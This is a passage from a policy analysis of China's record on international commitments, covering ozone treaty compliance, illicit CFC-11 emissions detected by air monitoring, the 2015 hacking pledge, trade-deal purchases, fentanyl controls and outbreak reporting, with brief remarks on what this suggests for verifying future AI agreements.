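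In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment, which added hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) to the Montreal Protocol. HFCs replaced many of the older gases and do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. China accepted the amendment in 2021. According to Climate Cooperation China, the country's current national plan would cut production of hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which are among the older gases, by 67.5 percent by 2025 and 97.5 percent by 2030. The plan would cut HFC production by only 10 percent by 2029.

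China's household appliance association, CHEAA, reports that the country's HFC quotas for 2026 rose by 5,963 tonnes to 797,845 tonnes. The increase did not breach the Kigali Amendment, because its limits count each gas by its warming effect, and China cut its quotas for some of the most potent HFCs while allowing more of the weaker ones. But the amendment has required little sacrifice so far, so China's compliance is weak evidence.

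The Fund may have less money for the next stage. It received a record $965 million for 2024–2026, according to KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that the Protocol's expert panel estimated developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029. The parties settled the new amount in Kigali in November 2026. VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) puts it at $695 million, little more than half the panel's lower estimate. That figure needs confirmation. It has the same digits as the previous total in a different order, so it could be a misprint.

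A large cut to the Multilateral Fund would test China's commitment to the Montreal Protocol. China said in 1996 that it would meet the Protocol's requirements provided it received sufficient funds and technology, and it could cite that condition to justify slower progress. If China kept to its phaseout schedule anyway, that would be better evidence of its commitment than its compliance in the years when the Fund paid in full.

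In December 1994 the Fund was nearly $10 million short of what it needed for eligible projects because donors had paid late. China offered to wait for its own money so that other countries could be paid first. Some experts suspected that donors had slowed their payments once developing countries joined.

### What the money changed

Zhao and Ortolano conclude that the Fund was the main reason China ratified and complied with the Protocol. The evidence is indirect, and much of it comes from officials who managed the Fund's projects. Their office had gained equipment, training, foreign travel and influence over other ministries from the Fund, so they may have overrated its importance.

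Methyl bromide, a pesticide, allows a rough comparison of China's behaviour with and without funding. Amendments from 1992 onwards restricted it, but China could not get substantial funding for alternatives until it ratified them. It had still not done so when Zhao and Ortolano wrote. The environment agency favoured ratification, but the agriculture ministry and the tobacco monopoly opposed it. China had thus joined only the part of the treaty that came with money, and was complying with that part. China also doubted that the alternatives would work in its soils and climate, so money was not the only difference. It has since joined the amendments.

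Some of the phaseout would probably have happened without the Fund. China introduced an environmental label for refrigerators in 1993 after manufacturers asked for one to help them meet European requirements. By July 1998, 27 refrigerator makers, out of fewer than 40 in the country, had earned it by using little or no CFC. Some did so to export to Europe, but many others expected the label to increase their sales in China. Small foam manufacturers with only local customers would have been less likely to change for such reasons.

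China made its cuts after joining the Protocol, unlike the countries Downs and colleagues had in mind when they called the original agreement shallow. Its production grew for years and fell only once the quotas and payments were in place. The treaty was therefore fairly deep for China, though the Fund kept the sacrifice small. This record is good evidence that China will make a large, lasting change to its industry if others help to pay for it. It shows much less about whether China would keep a promise that meant losing money or power without compensation.

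### What auditors could not see

The Fund's checks were strongest at factories that China had declared, where auditors could read production records and see whether machinery was still in place. The auditors had no comparable way to find undeclared factories, and most of the small foam manufacturers had been outside the system in the 1990s.

National totals did not solve this problem, because the Protocol defines a country's consumption as its production plus imports minus exports. Officials calculate it from reported figures rather than by measuring what manufacturers use. If a hidden factory sells a banned gas to a local foam maker, the sale appears in neither production nor consumption, so the accounts can balance despite the omission.

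That is how illicit production of CFC-11 could continue after China had closed its declared plants. Scientists found the gas by sampling the air. In July 2026 the Executive Committee decided to pilot projects to improve such monitoring, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026).

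## Air measurements: the illicit CFC-11 emissions and their end

A hidden factory can keep its sales out of the national accounts, but its gas eventually leaks into air that anyone can sample. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) fills flasks with air about once a week at 12 remote sites between the Canadian Arctic and the South Pole. The concentration of CFC-11 fell at a steady rate from 2002 to 2012, and then the decline slowed by about half, although scientists had expected it to speed up after production stopped. Montzka, Dutton and colleagues concluded in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (2018) that somebody was probably making the gas again. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, and the Montreal Protocol had banned it from 2010.

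### How a slower decline revealed new emissions

Sunlight high in the atmosphere destroys CFC-11, but only about 2 percent of it a year, according to the Associated Press (2018). The amount in the air therefore changes each year by whatever people emit minus whatever sunlight destroys. Rearranging this gives the emissions:

emissions = yearly change in the amount in the air + (amount in the air ÷ lifetime)

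The lifetime is the average time a CFC-11 molecule survives in the atmosphere, which Montzka and colleagues assumed to be 57.5 years. Scientists call this calculation a one-box model because it treats the whole atmosphere as a single well-mixed container.

Sunlight destroys about 1/57.5, or 1.7 percent, of the CFC-11 in the air each year, so without emissions the concentration would have fallen at that rate. Between 2002 and 2012 the air held an average of about 6.0 million tonnes, of which sunlight destroyed about 104,000 tonnes a year. The total fell by only 0.85 percent, or 51,000 tonnes, a year. Leaks from old foam and machines must therefore have added about 53,000 tonnes a year, replacing about half of what sunlight destroyed.

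The table repeats the calculation for later years, using rates of decline from *A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021). The last column gives published estimates from more detailed models. The ± figures are one standard deviation, so the true value has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying within the range. They leave out uncertainty about CFC-11's lifetime in the atmosphere.

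| Period | CFC-11 in the air (million tonnes) | Decline per year | Emissions by the formula (tonnes a year) | Published estimate (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–2012 | 6.0 | 0.85% | 53,000 | 54,000 ± 3,000 |
| 2014–2018 | 5.6 | 0.5% | 69,000 | 69,000 ± 5,000 |
| 2019 | 5.5 | 0.7–1.0% | 41,000–57,000 | 52,000 ± 5,000 |

The 2019 row has a range because the decline sped up during the year. The close match in the other rows is partly luck, since the published estimates use slightly different lifetimes and allow for the time air takes to mix.

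The lifetime is the least certain number in the formula. Scientists think it lies between 43 and 67 years, which would put emissions in 2014–2018 between 56,000 and 102,000 tonnes a year. But a different lifetime shifts the estimate for the earlier period in the same direction, so the increase between the two periods stays between about 14,000 and 17,000 tonnes a year. Air samples are therefore much more reliable evidence that emissions rose than of how large they were.

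A slower decline could also mean that less CFC-11 was reaching the upper atmosphere, where sunlight destroys it. Montzka and colleagues tested this by comparing the hemispheres. Most industry is in the north, so new emissions should raise concentrations there first. The gap between north and south did grow by half after 2012. Without new emissions, a gap that large would require air to take 1.7 years to mix between the hemispheres instead of 1.1, and other industrial gases showed no such slowdown. Simulations with real weather records suggested that changes in the winds could account for up to half of the apparent rise in emissions. The 2018 paper put the rise at 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes a year before correcting for the winds. The 2021 paper used three more years of data and a second global network of stations, and still found a rise of 13,000 ± 7,000 tonnes a year after making that correction.

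The gas could also have leaked from old foam and cooling equipment, which held about 1.4 million tonnes of CFC-11 in 2008. For these leaks to explain the measurements, the share escaping each year would have had to double in about 15 years. Demolishing old buildings might release more, but a rise from demolition should have appeared first in rich countries, which used most of the CFC-11 in the 1970s, and American emissions were falling. Accidental production in other chemical processes should have been small. New production was therefore the most likely source.

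### Finding the source

The first clue to the location came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn. In its samples, the levels of other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts had risen and fallen together since at least 2009. CFC-11 levels began to rise and fall with them only after 2012. Montzka and colleagues did a rough calculation for China but said that they could not firmly identify the source country from their data.

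Two months later the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam manufacturers. Of the 21 companies it contacted, 18 said they worked with CFC-11, McLaughlin (2018) reports. The 18 were in ten provinces, and EIA's *Blowing It* calls the use of the gas "common practice across the industry". Suppliers sold it already mixed with flame retardants and other additives. Owners and managers told EIA they knew CFC-11 was illegal but used it because it was cheap, according to UPI (2018).

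These interviews revealed the motive, which air samples could not show. China was cutting the supply of HCFC-141b, a legal gas for blowing foam, and one company representative said it cost $150 a tonne more than CFC-11. EIA estimated that up to 3,500 small and medium-sized companies could have switched to CFC-11, according to Global Insulation. That estimate is much weaker evidence than the interviews, because investigators did not choose the 21 companies at random. But the timing fits the motive, because CFC-11 emissions began to rise in 2013, the first year of the HCFC ceilings that China had agreed with the Multilateral Fund. The Protocol's limits on HCFCs may have helped to revive the market for CFC-11, a more harmful gas.

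In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced much of the source to China, using frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. Both stations lie downwind of China and had recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever polluted air passed over. The spikes grew after 2012. Stations in Europe, North America and Australia recorded nothing similar, according to Science News' *Emissions of a banned ozone-destroying chemical have been traced to China*.

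Scientists run weather models backwards to map where the emissions behind the spikes came from. In the Mauna Loa work, they followed 100,000 simulated parcels of air back from Hawaii for up to 30 days to see which regions the air had crossed near the ground. They then use the model to calculate how large a spike each region would cause at the station for every thousand tonnes it emits in a year.

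A simplified example with invented numbers shows how this identifies a source. Suppose that on Monday every thousand tonnes a year emitted in region A raises the station's reading by 3 units, every thousand from region B raises it by 1, and the station records a spike of 10. On Thursday, after the wind has shifted, the effects are 1 unit for A and 3 for B, and the spike is 6. Only emissions of 3,000 tonnes a year from A and 1,000 from B fit both days. Real studies use years of readings and a fine grid of regions. Because the readings never fit perfectly, scientists look for the map of emissions that fits best, and they run several models to see how much the result depends on the method.

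Rigby and his colleagues found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, which was 40 to 60 percent of the global rise. Most of the increase came from Shandong, Hebei and the surrounding provinces, according to Dialogue Earth. *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11* (Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues, 2021), from the Protocol's scientific panel, later gave a similar estimate with wider margins. It put the regional rise at 7,000 ± 4,000 tonnes a year, or 60 ± 40 percent of the global rise. Chinese scientists helped write the report and advised on it, so foreign researchers were not the only ones to attribute the rise to eastern China.

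Nobody has located the source of the remaining emissions. The Gosan and Hateruma stations mainly detect emissions from a part of China where about 35 percent of its people live. The rest could have come from elsewhere in China, as EIA's findings in ten provinces might suggest, or from another country with no station downwind. The panel notes that few regions of the world have stations close enough to measure emissions this way. The evidence that China was a large source is strong, but nobody knows whether it was the only one.

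### How much CFC-11 was made

Emissions understate production, because most of the CFC-11 stays inside the foam and leaks out over decades. Industry estimates suggest that 4 to 10 percent escapes during production and 17 to 50 percent when the foam is made. Montzka and colleagues used these figures in 2021 to calculate that unreported world production averaged between 25,000 and 100,000 tonnes a year from 2013 to 2018, or 150,000 to 600,000 tonnes in total. The upper end seems doubtful, since all developing countries together reported producing less than 50,000 tonnes a year at their peak in the late 1990s, when production was legal.

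New foam had added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock of CFC-11 by the start of 2020. Eastern China's share was at most about 112,000 tonnes. This gas will keep escaping for decades even if nobody makes any more.

The damage to the ozone layer was small because the emissions did not last long. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that from 2012 to 2019 the world emitted 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes more CFC-11 than expected. The extra emissions should delay the ozone layer's return to its 1980 condition by 0.4 to 1.3 years globally and 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol survived the breach, as Chayes and Chayes would expect.

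### China's response and the Protocol's

China's environment ministry rejected the 2019 findings but agreed to set up a monitoring network and raise penalties, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*. The Conversation (2019) reported that Chinese authorities had already found and closed some illegal plants over the previous several years. According to EIA, after it published its interviews, officials found more illegal production and use, and the plastics industry association called on its members to boycott illegal blowing agents.

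Nationwide inspections in late 2018 and 2019 found little CFC-11 production compared with what the air samples implied. In 2021, EIA still complained that China's enforcement figures neither matched what EIA's investigators had found nor explained the scale of the emissions. The inspectors may have missed the main producers or protected them, or the producers may have shut down before the inspectors arrived. Outsiders cannot tell which of these happened without an account of who made the gas.

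The Protocol's members discussed the emissions at a meeting in Vienna in July 2018. That November they adopted Decision XXX/3, which asked the Protocol's scientific and technical panels to investigate. Within a year, the technical panel judged that the most likely use of the CFC-11 was in insulating foam (TEAP, 2019). The scientific panel delayed its report until early 2021 to include new measurements. Ray Weiss of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography said that the members were also extending air measurements to "key regions of the globe" (University of Bristol, 2021).

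The Protocol limits each country's production and consumption, including production at factories the government doesn't know about. China was therefore probably in breach for about six years, even if Beijing was unaware of the illicit production. How much Beijing knew still matters for predicting how it would behave under another treaty.

### Local evasion or official tolerance

The Chinese government had very little to gain from illicit CFC-11 use. If the price difference of $150 a tonne was typical, even 100,000 tonnes a year would have saved the foam industry only $15 million. No government would sensibly risk the Multilateral Fund's $270 million for HCFC cuts, and its reputation under a treaty it had used to show good faith, for that. But a small foam manufacturer could save thousands of dollars a year with little risk of inspection. This looks like the weak administration that Chayes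 and Chayes describe, and it arose among the small foam firms that the environment agency had failed to reach in the 1990s.

Some local officials probably knew about the trade and let it continue, since they had jobs and tax revenue to protect. Weak administration does not fully explain how open the trade was. Managers told strangers on the telephone or in meetings that they were breaking the law, which they would hardly have done if they had expected a raid. Producers also needed large amounts of CFC-11's raw material, carbon tetrachloride, which is itself a controlled substance. The central government also failed for years to notice a market that a campaign group uncovered with a small investigation.

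The available evidence suggests that local firms evaded the ban, some local officials tolerated it, and Beijing was inattentive. It does not show that Beijing ordered the production or knowingly protected it, though the unexplained gap between the inspection findings and the air samples leaves room for doubt. A breach of this kind suggests that China can break a promise its leaders mean to keep when compliance depends on thousands of private firms. It is weaker evidence that the leaders themselves cheat.

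### What ended the emissions

Annual global emissions of CFC-11 fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to about their level before 2013. Annual emissions from eastern China fell by 10,000 ± 3,000 tonnes between 2014–2017 and 2019, to about 5,000 tonnes, which was lower than before the rise began. This drop accounted for about 60 ± 30 percent of the global decrease. At Mauna Loa, CFC-11 levels stopped rising and falling with those of other Asian pollutants. The pandemic cannot have caused the decrease, which came before it.

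Montzka and colleagues think tougher enforcement after 2017, in China and elsewhere, probably caused the decline. The order of events supports this view. Scientists published their findings in May 2018, the difference between the hemispheres began to shrink around the middle of that year, and by 2019 most of the excess had gone. However, natural variations in the winds make the start of the decline hard to date.

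Other measurements suggest that production began to fall before the publicity. Factories that make CFC-11 tend to release carbon tetrachloride and often CFC-12, another banned gas. Emissions of both from eastern China dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11. This timing suggests that production declined in 2017–2018, and foam makers may have used up their stocks afterwards. China was already running a broad campaign of environmental inspections in those years, which may have caught some producers independently of the ozone dispute. Beijing may also have had some warning, because Montzka had presented the uneven decline of CFC-11 at scientific meetings in 2016. Publicity therefore deserves some of the credit for ending the emissions, but it may not have started the decline.

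China's response compares well with its handling of missile exports, where most of the cases that Washington raised in 2022 stayed unresolved. The CFC-11 emissions had largely stopped within about two years of the first public report. The comparison is not entirely fair, since ending the use of a cheap foam ingredient cost China almost nothing and offended no ally. The cases also differ in how easily outsiders could check China's claims. When a government says it has dealt with an exporter, foreign diplomats may never find out whether it did, but the stations in Korea and Japan would have kept recording the CFC-11 if China had not stopped the emissions.

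Illicit production may not have ended completely. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that emissions in 2019 were still between 1,000 and 50,000 tonnes above what old foam and machines should have released. The range is wide because nobody knows exactly how much old CFC-11 remains or how fast it leaks. Lickley (2022) warns that this uncertainty undermines efforts to judge whether countries are complying with the Protocol. According to Cooling Post, Lickley and her colleagues revised the estimate of leaks from old stocks, found about 20,000 tonnes a year of unexplained emissions of each of three CFCs, and concluded that illegal production of CFC-11 had been larger than earlier studies had estimated. Unexplained emissions are a reason to investigate, but they do not prove cheating by themselves. Several developed regions have also had higher CFC-11 emissions than expected since the phaseout,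 without any sign of unreported production.

### HFC-23, a less successful case

HFC-23 is an unwanted by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and chemical raw material. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate as much as 14,600 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Factories can burn it cheaply, so the main question is whether they do.

In the 2000s, factories in developing countries, many of them Chinese, earned carbon credits under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism for destroying HFC-23, a by-product of making HCFC-22. They sold the credits to companies in richer countries. The credits were worth far more than the cost of burning the gas, so a factory could profit from making extra HCFC-22 just to destroy the by-product. The European Union stopped accepting these credits in 2013. The Multilateral Fund avoids this problem by paying only incremental costs.

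China and India, which made most of the world's HCFC-22, then began national programmes to destroy HFC-23 without the credits. Stanley and colleagues calculated in *Increase in global emissions of HFC-23 despite near-total expected reductions* (2020) that these programmes should have cut global emissions by 87 percent between 2014 and 2017. Air samples showed that emissions had risen to about 15,900 tonnes in 2018, the highest ever recorded. Either the factories had not destroyed as much as their governments reported, or somebody was making HCFC-22 without reporting it.

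Those global figures could not show how much of the excess came from China, India or other producers. The excess emissions also did not breach the Montreal Protocol at the time. The Kigali Amendment requires members to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable, but China did not accept it until 2021, so the same emissions would be much harder to defend today. If Chinese factories were responsible for the earlier emissions, the fault lay in inaccurate reports and an unfulfilled national programme.

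HFC-23 emissions have been slower to improve than CFC-11 emissions. Cooling Post reports that a later assessment by the Protocol's scientific panel still included HFC-23 among the gases with unexplained emissions. If ease of enforcement mattered most, HFC-23 should have improved faster, because it comes from a few large chemical plants that the government already knows about, while CFC-11 went to thousands of small foam makers. One possible reason is that a plant can own an incinerator, pass an inspection and still switch it off to save money. To catch this, inspectors would need continuous records of how much gas each plant makes and burns, or an air-sampling station close enough to tell one plant from another.

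## Pledges without inspectors: hacking, purchases, fentanyl and disease reports

Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan could check China's claims about CFC-11 without its permission. Many other promises have neither inspectors nor instruments to check them. Early AI agreements would probably lack both too, because leaders can announce a promise at a summit long before their officials agree on who may enter whose laboratories. China has made several such promises to the United States and the World Health Organization (WHO), and outsiders have had to judge its compliance by what they could count, such as network intrusions, shipments or patients.

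### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies a commercial advantage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*, they also promised to answer each other's requests for information about attacks, and they set up a dialogue to review the answers twice a year. Neither side could examine the other's hacking units.

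The pledge left both governments free to spy for military and political purposes. The word "knowingly" also let either government disown hackers it had not ordered to steal. The United States maintained that it did not steal trade secrets for American companies, so by its own account it gave up nothing. China also publicly denied such theft, but American officials accused it of a massive campaign. Associated Press' *Obama, China's Xi agree to curb economic cyberspying* (2015) reports that on the day of the agreement Obama asked, "Are words followed by action?" and threatened sanctions.

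The best early evidence came from FireEye, an American security company. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) examined 72 groups that FireEye suspected of working from China or for Chinese interests. It identified 262 successful intrusions by these groups between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The number fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Security executives and government advisers told Reuters that China appeared to be keeping its promise (*Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S*, 2016). FireEye sold protection against these attacks, so it had no commercial reason to play them down.

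However, the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. In May 2014 the United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking, its first such charges against officials of a foreign government. The timing suggests that punishment, or fear of more, had a larger effect than the pledge. FireEye also credits publicity about Chinese hacking since 2013 and Xi's military reforms. The main reorganisation of the military's hacking units came only on 31 December 2015, too late to have started the decline. But Xi's campaign against officers who used state resources for their own profit began earlier, and it may have stopped some hackers from stealing secrets on the side.

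Some of the hackers seem to have changed targets. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* (2016) cites a researcher at the Russian company Kaspersky Lab who reported a flurry of new attacks on Russia, India, Japan and South Korea from late 2015. One group had apparently stopped attacking American energy companies and turned to government and diplomatic targets in Russia and other former Soviet republics, which the pledge to Obama did not forbid.

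Thirteen of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan after the pledge. One had access to an American technology company's network from August 2015 to March 2016 and collected files on navigation software. The pledge forbade theft only for commercial advantage, so this could have been a breach, but an air force could use the software as well as a manufacturer. FireEye can usually tell commercial theft from ordinary spying by the target and the data taken, but finds this difficult when the data has both military and commercial uses and it cannot see who ends up using it.

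The United States later concluded that China had broken the pledge. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The alleged campaign had continued into 2018 and targeted companies that run other firms' computer systems, which gave the hackers access to many clients. The deputy attorney general said the campaign violated China's commitment. Several allies, including Britain, supported the accusation, which China denied. The two men have not stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

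By then the ministry had taken over much of the work that army units used to do, and its hackers were harder to catch. Part of the drop that FireEye recorded may therefore reflect a change in who did the hacking and how well they hid it. The charges also came during a trade war, which gave Washington more reason to accuse China and China less reason to hold back. The pledge probably reduced commercial hacking for a year or two, or at least kept it from rising again, but nobody outside the Chinese government can say when it stopped working.

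### Purchases under the Phase One deal

Purchases are much easier to count than intrusions. In January 2020, to pause the trade war, China promised to buy $200 billion more American goods and services over two years than it would have at its 2017 rate. Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute for International Economics tracked the goods purchases every month, using Chinese customs figures for imports and American figures for exports (Bown (2021), in *US-China phase one tracker*). Each government kept its own record of the same trade, so neither could easily falsify the total.

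China bought 57 percent of the US exports it had promised to buy, according to *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports* (Bown, 2022). That percentage makes China's performance look better than it was, because China could have reached 60 percent without increasing its purchases at all. Of the $502.4 billion it committed to buy, $302.4 billion was two more years of purchases at the 2017 level. China bought $13.6 billion less than that, for a total of $288.8 billion, according to The Wire China's *Bury the U.S.-China Trade Agreement* (2022).

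The agreement took effect on 14 February 2020, as COVID-19 was spreading. China blamed its shortfall in purchases on the pandemic, the world recession and disrupted supply chains. Travel, which counts as an American export when Chinese tourists and students pay for it, almost stopped. But the pandemic was only partly responsible for the first-year shortfall of more than 40 percent, according to a Peterson Institute report summarised by Fortune (2021).

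The targets were also unrealistic. China would have had to buy about 50 percent more in the first year than it had in 2017, and about 80 percent more in the second. Most American tariffs on Chinese goods and many of China's retaliatory tariffs stayed in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump's trade deal with China turned out to be a huge, costly* (2022). Meeting the targets was harder still because regulators had grounded Boeing's best-selling jet, the 737 MAX, and Washington was restricting exports of some of the technology that Chinese companies most wanted.

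The text gave China some legal defence for the shortfall. It said that purchases would follow market conditions, and it required the two governments to consult if an unforeseeable event caused delays. Unlike the WTO, it provided no neutral judge. Washington could have responded with new tariffs, but it never formally penalised the shortfall. China did better on promises that needed only a change in its rules, such as letting foreign firms own more of its financial companies and lifting some barriers to American food.

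The case counts against China even if the pandemic made the targets unreachable, because a government that intended to honour the deal should have resisted signing such high ones. But the American negotiators also had reason to know the figures were implausible. The deal is weak evidence about promises that a government can carry out by its own decision, such as halting a training run.

### Minerals and soybeans after Busan

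Trump and Xi agreed on a new truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025, and each government published its own account. The White House said China would "effectively eliminate" its export controls on critical minerals, but according to FDD (2025), China suspended two sets of controls for a year. One was a December 2024 ban on selling the United States gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. The other was a set of October 2025 rules on foreign products containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths.

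China kept the licensing system it had introduced in April 2025, which requires exporters to get permission to ship certain rare earths and magnets. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* (2026) points out that, after another summit in May 2026, the White House claimed only that China would address American concerns about shortages.

Whether China has kept its pledges depends on what one counts. The table uses figures from Global Trade Alert, a group that monitors trade policy; The Business Times' *China rare earth magnet exports to US drop before Xi-Trump meet* (2026); Newsroom America's *CSIS* (2026); and CSIS's *The U.S.-China Trade Truce Has Not Solved the Gallium Problem* (2026).

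| What is counted | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese magnet exports to the world, six months after Busan | same months of the four previous years | about 25% above normal |
| Chinese magnet exports to the United States, 2026 | 2024 | down 19% (504 tonnes a month, from 621) |
| American rare earth imports, a year after Busan | before the 2025 restrictions | down nearly 75% |
| Chinese exports of raw gallium, 2025 | 2024 | down 94%, with no recovery yet in 2026 |

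The worldwide figures also conflict for some products. Global Trade Alert found that no rare earth metal was below its earlier range, but Reuters' *Trump, Xi to weigh rare earth truce extension* (2026) reported that exports of heavy rare earths were still down by half. The two sources presumably group the metals differently or use different baseline years.

China sent more magnets to the rest of the world and fewer to the United States, which a general shortage cannot explain. Some American buyers may have found other suppliers or bought goods with the magnets already inside. But people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg in September that China hoped to offer more export licences as a bargaining chip, which suggests that officials were holding some back. China took the legal step it had announced but kept control over the supply. American officials have not judged China's compliance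 consistently. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, gave China a "passing grade" on minerals in May 2026, then demanded in November that it fully implement its commitments.

The soybean promise was more precise, at least in the American version. Washington said China would buy 12 million tonnes by the end of 2025 and 25 million in each of the next three years. China did not confirm these numbers at first, according to Westcott's *China's purchases of US soybeans stall despite trade truce*. *China's soy purchases hit 12 million tons to meet US pledge* (Gu and Cang, 2026) reports that China reached 12 million tonnes in January 2026, after the deadline had moved to February. That figure counts orders, and many of the cargoes had not yet been loaded. State companies bought the beans, many of them for national reserves, at a time when private Chinese processors would have lost money on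 American beans. Beijing can evidently meet a purchase target when it considers the target worthwhile.

The sacrifice was small, however. China had almost stopped buying American soybeans earlier in 2025 in retaliation for tariffs, and its promise to buy 25 million tonnes a year would not fully restore that trade. It had bought 26.8 million tonnes in 2024, according to *China's Latest Soybean Purchase Agreement Falls Short of Replacing Lost U.S. Exports* (Luck and Grant-Chapman, 2025).

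By November 2026 China was on track to meet its soybean target for the year but had bought only a fraction of the other farm goods it had promised, according to Head Topics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* (2026). The White House says China agreed to buy $17 billion of these other goods a year. China's commerce ministry says it is open to buying more only if both governments carry out a plan for reciprocal tariff cuts, which they have not finalised (The Business Times' *US urges China to meet rare earths, agriculture commitments* (2026)).

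China accuses the United States of breaking the truce too. Days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Washington tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American AI chips in data centers abroad. China's commerce ministry said this violated the two leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), but no public text shows whether it did. A week after the summit, Washington announced plans for a new 20 percent tariff on Chinese goods over excess manufacturing capacity.

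China still extended its suspension of the minerals export ban, but only until 27 January 2027. That is close to the end of the tariff truce on 10 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Both governments prefer short promises that they can withdraw if the other disappoints them. An AI agreement with such short terms could end because of a tariff dispute.

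### Fentanyl and the chemicals behind it

Fentanyl is a synthetic opioid so strong that a few milligrams can kill. In the 2010s Chinese sellers mailed it directly to American customers. China had banned 25 fentanyl-type drugs one by one, but chemists could alter the molecule slightly and sell a version not on the list. In December 2018 Xi promised Trump that China would control the whole class. The rule took effect on 1 May 2019 and defined the banned drugs by their chemical structure, so new variants were automatically illegal.

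China did all it had promised within five months, and American drug officials reported that direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China almost stopped. But Mexican gangs took over production and bought the ingredients, known as precursors, largely from Chinese suppliers. China's promise did not cover these chemicals. Annual American deaths from synthetic opioids kept rising and passed 70,000 in 2021.

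Precursors are harder to ban because many have legal uses, and chemists can avoid a controlled ingredient by starting from an earlier one. China also objected that a seller could not be responsible for what a foreign buyer did with a lawful chemical. That defence is weaker for three precursors that a UN commission put under international control in March 2022. As a party to the relevant UN convention, China was required to control them, but it did not do so until September 2024.

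Politics caused part of the delay. In August 2022 China suspended cooperation with the United States on drugs to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. It resumed cooperation in November 2023, when Xi met Biden in California. The United States had also damaged the arrangement in 2020 by putting a forensic institute of China's police ministry on an export blacklist over abuses in Xinjiang, even though American officials wanted the ministry's help against traffickers. It removed the institute from the list as part of the 2023 deal.

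Cooperation then improved, and a joint working group began meeting in January 2024. Trump nevertheless imposed tariffs on Chinese goods in February 2025, saying China was doing too little about fentanyl, and doubled them to 20 percent in March. In July China banned nitazenes, another family of strong opioids, as a class. After Busan, Trump halved the tariffs, and China began requiring licences for exports of 13 drug-making chemicals to North America. In Shenzhen the two governments again promised more cooperation on drugs, according to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

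American deaths from synthetic opioids fell by about a third in 2024. Tighter Chinese controls may have helped by making precursors scarcer, but wider use of naloxone, which reverses overdoses, and a fall in the number of people at risk may also have contributed. The death rate is therefore a poor measure of Chinese compliance. The number of suppliers China prosecutes would be a better one, but outsiders depend mostly on Beijing for that information.

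China has tended to take formal steps quickly on fentanyl, minerals and Phase One, but to be slower or less reliable where a promise required continuing effort. A ban on a list of AI models could fail as the early fentanyl bans did, because a developer could change a model slightly and rename it. A rule covering every model above a set amount of compute would be closer to the 2019 ban on fentanyl drugs as a class. Even then, companies might switch to training methods that use less compute or move the work to data centers in a country outside the agreement.

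China suspended drug talks with the United States over Taiwan, and two years later it suspended nuclear talks for the same reason. Drug cooperation was easy to give up because fentanyl kills far more Americans than Chinese. China might be less willing to suspend talks on advanced AI because an accident could harm both countries, but nuclear war could too, and China still suspended the nuclear talks.

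### Reporting outbreaks

The International Health Regulations now require nearly every country to report dangerous outbreaks to the WHO. When SARS, which went on to kill 774 people worldwide, appeared in Guangdong province in November 2002, the regulations covered only cholera, plague and yellow fever. China therefore broke no rule by not telling the WHO about it until February 2003, but it then understated the epidemic. In April a retired army surgeon, Jiang Yanyong, revealed that Beijing's military hospitals had many more cases than the government admitted. Within weeks officials raised the city's case count from 37 to 339, and the Communist Party dismissed the health minister and Beijing's mayor.

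Governments rewrote the regulations in 2005, largely because of SARS. A country must now assess an urgent event within 48 hours and, if the event meets at least two of four criteria, notify the WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. The criteria are that the event is serious, is unusual or unexpected, could spread abroad, and could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them, and the government should give a first reply within 24 hours. But the WHO cannot enter a country without permission or punish one that stays silent.

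After SARS, China also built an electronic system through which hospitals could report infections directly to the national authorities. When people in eastern China fell ill with a new bird flu called H7N9 in March 2013, China notified the WHO and shared the virus's genetic sequence promptly. Foreign scientists praised China for this.

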